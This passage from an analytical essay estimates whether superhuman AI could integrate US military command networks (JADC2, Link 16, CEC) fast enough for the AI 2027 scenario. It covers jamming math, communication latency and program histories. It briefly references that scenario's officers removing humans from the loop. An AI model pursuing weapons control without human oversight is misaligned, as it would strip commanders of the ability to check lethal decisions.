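The loss of one aircraft had a clearer effect. On 27 March an Iranian attack in Saudi Arabia badly damaged an E-3 Sentry, a type of radar aircraft that the Air Force once wanted to replace with its Advanced Battle Management System. The Air Force had only 16, about half of them fit to fly, and had sent six to the region. Kelly Grieco of the Stimson Center, a think tank, told Defense News, in remarks carried by Military Times, that with five left, commanders could keep one continuously on station but would have gaps whenever they needed a second. During those gaps it would be harder to coordinate many aircraft at once, a problem that daily strike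 totals wouldn't show.

Electronic attacks were widespread but difficult to attribute. By early March, more than 1,100 ships in the Gulf region had suffered disruption to satellite navigation or to the system that broadcasts their positions, a maritime intelligence company told Wired (*Attacks on GPS Spike Amid US and Israeli War on Iran*, 2026). Some ships appeared on maps to be inland. But an electronic warfare expert quoted in Sky News' *Everyone is doing it* said the United States and Gulf states were jamming too. Former officials thought US forces were almost certainly jamming Iran's satellite communications, according to Breaking Defense's *How US military space operators are likely aiding the fight in Iran* (2026).

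Iran's own network was under much heavier attack. By the White House's count, US forces hit more than 2,000 command-and-control targets in 38 days. Iranian missile and drone launches had fallen by more than 90 percent by late March, but the remaining launches still hit radars, communications terminals and aircraft. Grieco said planners had underestimated how much targeting intelligence Iran had gathered on fixed US sites before the war. A crew that already has the coordinates of a satellite dish needs little from headquarters except permission to fire, which it may have received in advance.

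China would be a far more dangerous opponent. Philip Sheers of the Center for a New American Security, another think tank, described its missile threat as "orders of magnitude larger" than Iran's and harder to suppress. China also destroyed one of its own weather satellites in 2007, showing that it could attack satellites directly. The Iran war provides little evidence of how JADC2 would work if the terminals, relay aircraft and satellites all came under attack in the same week.

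### What jamming does to the data

Military planners call it contested communications when an enemy jams, hacks or destroys the links a force depends on. Links under jamming often slow down before they fail completely. The mathematician Claude Shannon showed in 1948 that the most data a radio channel can carry without errors is

C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

where C is the data rate in bits per second, B is the width of the channel in hertz, and S/N is the strength of the signal divided by the strength of the noise. A jammer adds noise.

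A channel one megahertz wide, with a signal 1,000 times stronger than the noise, can carry at most about 10 million bits per second, enough to send a five-megabyte satellite image in four seconds. If a jammer makes the noise 100 times stronger than the signal, the limit falls to about 14,000 bits per second, and the same image takes 46 minutes. Real radios carry less than Shannon's limit allows, but they can escape some of the jamming by hopping between frequencies or aiming a narrow beam.

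Short messages would still get through. If a position report takes 200 bytes, the jammed channel can carry about nine of them a second. But if 500 units share the channel, each can update its position only about once every 56 seconds. The map at headquarters might look complete because it would still show all 500 units, even though some positions were almost a minute old. An AI in a distant data centre would receive the same outdated positions, and without images it would have fewer ways to notice a mistake.

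Losing satellites makes it harder to communicate over long distances because radios that need a clear path between them can't reach far past the horizon. Two ships with antennas 20 metres above the water lose direct contact at about 37 kilometres. An aircraft flying at 10,000 metres can reach a ship about 430 kilometres away, so it can relay messages between ships that can't reach each other. That gives the enemy a good reason to shoot it down. The Army's new system can switch between satellites, private 5G and ground links, according to the U.S. Army's *Army leaders*. This helps only if the enemy can't block them all at once.

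Transmitting is also dangerous. Lawrence reports that in Ukraine, even a small signal can lead within minutes to a drone attack on the unit that sent it. Units therefore have a reason to stay silent, so headquarters may lose track of them even when the radios work.

### A launcher on the road

Suppose a drone spots a mobile missile launcher travelling at 60 km/h, or one kilometre a minute. The report takes five minutes to reach an AI in Florida, and the AI's order takes another five to reach a missile battery. Even if the AI decides instantly, the launcher could be 10 kilometres from its last reported position when the order arrives. If it could have gone in any direction, the battery has to search a circle of about 314 square kilometres.

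A map would narrow the search, because a launcher on a single road must be somewhere along a 20-kilometre stretch. A superhuman AI might also guess well where the crew was heading. But the crew could stop under a bridge, and the AI would need new data to detect that, however intelligent it was.

Now suppose the commander had already authorised the battery to attack launchers in that area, and the drone could contact the battery directly. If the whole exchange took 20 seconds, the launcher would have moved at most about 330 metres, and the search circle would cover about a third of a square kilometre, 900 times smaller than before. The local decision could be considerably worse than the AI's and still have a better chance of destroying the launcher.

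A bad link disrupts central direction more than delegated command, because each central decision requires information to reach headquarters and an order to get back. Units under delegated command need headquarters mainly when the plan changes. US Army doctrine already favours delegation, which it calls "mission command". Commanders explain the purpose of an operation and let subordinates decide how to achieve it.

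Delegation also has drawbacks. If three batteries see the same launcher and can't talk to each other, all three may fire at it. They may also not know that a friendly aircraft is passing through the area. Wasted missiles matter in a long war. CSIS estimates that US forces used 43 percent of their prewar stock of Patriot interceptors against Iran in less than six weeks. A central headquarters is better placed to ration such weapons, and rationing decisions can usually wait ten minutes.

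A superhuman AI could therefore remain very useful to a force with poor communication links. It could plan strikes on fixed targets before jamming began, decide how many missiles each area gets, and write instructions for situations that local units might face. It couldn't direct each attack on a moving launcher unless a copy ran close to the fighting. That copy would need power, cooling, and a computer small enough to move with a brigade. At Fort Irwin, the Army had trouble keeping even its satellite terminals cool.

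## Turning JADC2's pace into an estimate for AGI scenarios

In *AI 2027*, about ten months pass between the President's question about command networks and the officers' decision to take humans out of the loop. JADC2 has already taken seven years, but without help from superhuman AI. Adjusting for that help requires an estimate of how long the work takes people, and JADC2's record supports several estimates.

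### Choosing the finishing line

JADC2's first goals date from July 2019. The Pentagon announced the minimum viable capability about four and a half years later and ordered Maven to become a program of record just under seven years after the start. The original aim of connecting every sensor to every shooter has no completion date, and officials have dropped it.

The 2024 announcement was about connecting software, while the 2026 order changed how the Pentagon pays for and manages software its staff already used. Budget documents quoted by DefenseScoop call this a "transition of Joint C2 from rapidly deployed product to program of record". Neither event let a commander send an order from Maven directly into a destroyer's computers.

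The Pentagon may have other criteria for when JADC2 is complete that outsiders can't see. GAO lists two JADC2 campaign plans, for 2027 and 2030, that set goals with deadlines and contain classified elements. But GAO found that these plans, like other documents it reviewed, gave no way to track progress.

How complete the network must be depends on the scenario. An AI that advises generals might need little more than the 2024 version of JADC2, extended to more headquarters. An AI that aims every service's weapons needs a system the Pentagon hasn't built or scheduled, so estimates of five or seven years are too short for that scenario.

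### Link 16

JADC2 might also be unusually slow, so military networks that worked are a useful comparison. Link 16 is a secure, jam-resistant data link that US and allied aircraft, ships and ground units use to share tracks. Engineers at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, demonstrated a prototype in 1972 and 1973. In 1975 the Pentagon put the Air Force in charge of developing the first terminals, the radios that connect a platform to the network. GAO's *The Joint Tactical Information Distribution System* (1980) reported slow progress, ineffective management and a disagreement between the Air Force and the Navy over the technical approach.

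The next twelve years were not much better, according to GAO's *Military Communications* (1992). The first terminals were too big for fighters. In 1989 the Pentagon approved limited production of a smaller type, although its own testing staff recommended waiting. In a test the following year, none of the platforms completed a full mission without a critical software failure. The Army cut its planned purchase from about 700 terminals to 23, then raised it again but budgeted for only 48 a year. At that rate, buying 700 would have taken more than 14 years.

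GAO suggested that Congress stop paying for more terminals until they had passed their tests and the Pentagon had justified the program again. The Pentagon replied that its strategy was working well and that most of the cuts reflected the end of the Cold War. GAO (1992) lists its suggestion as not implemented.

Link 16 then succeeded, largely through a smaller and cheaper terminal that GAO had mentioned as an alternative. The dates are in the Department of the Navy's *Multifunctional Information Distribution System (MIDS) December 2021 Selected Acquisition Report (SAR)* (2022). The Joint Requirements Oversight Council approved the need for the new terminal in April 1990, full production began in September 2003, and the program delivered its 10,000th terminal in January 2016. By March 2022 it had fielded more than 14,800, including later versions, to US forces and more than 59 foreign partners.

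GAO's 2025 criticism of JADC2 resembles what it wrote about Link 16 in 1992, so an unfavorable audit partway through a program is much better evidence that the network will be late than that it will fail, for which it is only weak evidence.

Upgrading Link 16 was slow too. In November 2013 the Navy's program office began a project, planned to take 39 months, to give the terminals new encryption and let them avoid certain frequencies. Development and acceptance testing took 74 months, finishing in January 2020. US forces met the National Security Agency's January 2022 deadline for modernising the link, but that was eight years after the project began.

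### The Navy's shared radar picture

The Navy's Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC) is a closer match for the missile boat problem. It lets ships and aircraft share raw radar measurements instead of finished tracks, so it keeps the detail that a gateway would lose. Every ship combines the same measurements into the same picture. *The Cooperative Engagement Capability* (1995), an article from the Johns Hopkins University laboratory that conceived the system, explains that a ship can then guide a missile to a target its own radar never detects.

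This takes more than a translator. Each ship needed a special antenna, an atomic clock and a cabinet of 30 microprocessors. Engineers also had to modify each type of combat system to use radar data from elsewhere as if it were the ship's own.

The laboratory had the idea in the early 1970s and first tried a prototype at sea in 1990. An audit by the Department of Defense's Inspector General dates the program's start to fiscal year 1985. The department's *Modernized Selected Acquisition Report (MSAR) Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC)* lists development approval in May 1995, initial capability in September 1996, full production in April 2002 and full capability in May 2005.

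The Navy planned to declare the initial capability before operational testing, so that date is no firmer than the date for JADC2's minimum viable capability. The 1995 article projected that the Navy would complete the system within ten years, which was about right. But it also projected that the Navy's radar aircraft would have the system by 1999, and the airborne version didn't reach initial capability until 2005.

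| Network | Start | Finish | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link 16 | Air Force takes charge, 1975 | Full production of the smaller terminal, 2003 | 28 |
| Link 16 | Approval of the need for a smaller terminal, 1990 | 10,000th smaller terminal, 2016 | 26 |
| CEC | Program begins, fiscal 1985 | Full capability, 2005 | About 20 |
| CEC | Development approval, May 1995 | Initial capability, September 1996 | 1.3 |
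| CEC | Development approval, May 1995 | Full capability, May 2005 | 10 |
| JADC2 | First goals, 2019 | Minimum viable capability, 2024 | About 5 |
| JADC2 | First goals, 2019 | Program-of-record order, 2026 | About 7 |
| JADC2 | First goals, 2019 | Every sensor to every shooter | No date |

CEC took 16 months or 20 years, depending on the dates chosen. Anyone who quotes a duration for a military network should therefore say what had already happened by the start date.

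### Whether JADC2 is the right comparison

JADC2 doesn't look unusually slow next to these networks. Link 16 and CEC also give an optimistic picture of how long such programs take, because both succeeded. An average completion time leaves out programs that never finished, such as the Transformational Satellite Communications System.

However, both networks needed new equipment on every platform, so they are better guides to connecting weapons, while Maven's rapid spread is a better guide to connecting staff. Link 16 also depended on cooperation with allies, which *Multifunctional Information Distribution System (MIDS) Program Case Study* notes can lengthen a schedule. A purely American network would avoid that delay.

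The successful networks also reduce the work that remains. Thousands of platforms already have Link 16, so a superhuman AI in 2028 or 2030 wouldn't have to wait for it to be developed. The useful number for a forecast is therefore how long the remaining work would take once the AI arrives, which could be much less than JADC2's age.

### A simple model

The following formula is an illustration, not a forecast:

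T = T₀ × [(1 − p) + p/s]

T₀ is how long the remaining work would take people without superhuman AI, p is the share of that time that AI can compress, s is how many times faster AI does that share, and T is the resulting duration. The same reasoning is behind Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to work out how much a faster processor helps when only part of a program can use it.

The estimate uses s = 50, the speed-up in AI research that the AI Futures Project gives Agent-4. The available time is the ten months from August 2027 to mid-2028. Both numbers are proxies, because the scenario gives neither a speed-up nor a finishing date for military integration.

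Suppose seven years of work remain, or 84 months, and AI can compress 90 percent of it. The compressible part shrinks from 75.6 months to about 1.5. The other 8.4 months of work proceed at the old pace, so the total is 9.9 months, which just fits the window. This table shows the smallest p at which the work fits the window for different values of T₀ and s.

| Work remaining (T₀) | s = 10 | s = 50 | s = 1,000 |
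|---|---|---|---|
| 7 years | 98% | 90% | 88% |
| 5 years | 93% | 85% | 83% |
| 2 years | 65% | 60% | 58% |

Raising the AI's speed-up from 50 to 1,000 times lowers the required share by only about two percentage points, because at 50 the compressible work already takes so little time that nearly all the delay comes from the rest. Whether superintelligence would be 50 or 1,000 times faster than human engineers therefore makes almost no difference to whether the scenario's military dates are possible.

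The length of the window matters more. If the military had 16 months, until the end of 2028, the required shares at s = 50 would fall to 83, 75 and 34 percent.

*AI 2027* includes an example of this effect. In March 2027, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each working 30 times faster, but its algorithmic research speeds up only fourfold because coding isn't the only thing that limits it. If military integration also sped up fourfold overall, seven years of work would take 21 months, five years would take 15 months, and two years would take six months, so only the two-year case would fit the window.

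### How large p might be

Nobody has measured p for a military network, but the history of Link 16 and CEC allows a rough guess, assuming that AI could compress everything before full production and nothing after it. This assumption is optimistic about the period before full production, which includes sea trials and arguments between the services, but it ignores the chance that AI might also speed up factories and installation afterward.

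For the smaller Link 16 terminal, 161 of the 309 months between the approved need and the 10,000th terminal came before full production, so p is 52 percent. For CEC, 83 of the 120 months between development approval and full capability came before full production, so p is 69 percent. With seven years of work remaining, these values of p give totals of about 3.4 and 2.3 years. With two years remaining, they give 12 and 8 months, so the ten-month window is about right in that case.

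Software-heavy work might do better than this. AI can now write much of the code, as the Bun rewrite showed, and software kept failing in the 1990 test of Link 16. As early as 1985, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Harvest and Seedtime in C3I* predicted that machines would soon write much of the military's software, and do it better than people. But automated coding, even if it had arrived on time, would not have settled how many terminals the Army wanted.

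### What the model leaves out

**Overlapping work.** The formula adds up the parts of the job as if they happened one after another. If ten systems each need a six-month approval, the approvals take five years in sequence but six months if officials handle them all at once. Much of JADC2's delay may come from work that more staff could do in parallel, although AI-written adapters would add to the review queue.

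The formula assumes that officials keep their peacetime pace, but they might work faster in a war. If they worked *w* times faster, the first term would become (1 − p)/w. With w = 4 and seven years of work remaining, the required p falls from 90 to 57 percent. With two years remaining, the work would take six months even if AI compressed none of it. Getting officials to decide four times faster would help far more than making the AI 20 times faster. Some wartime requests in 2026 moved that quickly, though agreements between allies might not.

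An AI doesn't need every connection to be useful. The minimum viable capability took about six months, and a job of that size would fit the window without any AI help. This is a serious objection to using T₀ = 7 for an AI adviser or one new drone unit, though not for the whole joint force.

**Later AGI dates.** A later date for superintelligence would lower T₀, and ordinary AI could help with the work in the meantime. The current spending plan for Maven runs to 2031, so two years of remaining work is a reasonable guess for headquarters software, but it's probably too low for weapons. The systems to connect also keep changing. The Navy's program still listed interoperability between systems as a technical risk at the end of 2023, 27 years after CEC's initial capability.

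**The hardest work may come last.** The table treats T₀ and p as independent, but engineers often finish the easy software first and leave the certifications, refits and disputes over money for later. If AI could compress only 30 percent of the final two years, the work would take 17 months. Having less work left would then shorten the schedule less than the table suggests.

### Evidence that would change the estimate

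Some of the missing numbers would be fairly easy to get:

- A public count of the systems the Pentagon means to connect, and how many it has connected, would finally give T₀ a basis. GAO's first recommendation asks for something close to this.
- T₀ for weapons would fall if ordinary units began sending orders from Maven directly into another service's weapons, without engineers standing by. One more successful demonstration would change it much less.
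- If Congress holds Maven's budget near the 2026 level, or the Army's new network slips past 2032, T₀ should rise.
- The benchmarks for security approval that Carroll couldn't find would show how much of the wait is paperwork that AI could prepare.
- The time leaders take to waive rules or move data in the next crisis would give a value for *w*.

The most useful evidence about p would be a trial in which a leading AI model connects two real military systems, timed from the start of work until a unit is allowed to use the result. If a job that normally takes two years took six months, p would be about 77 percent. If it took 18 months because the finished code waited for approval, p would be about 26 percent.
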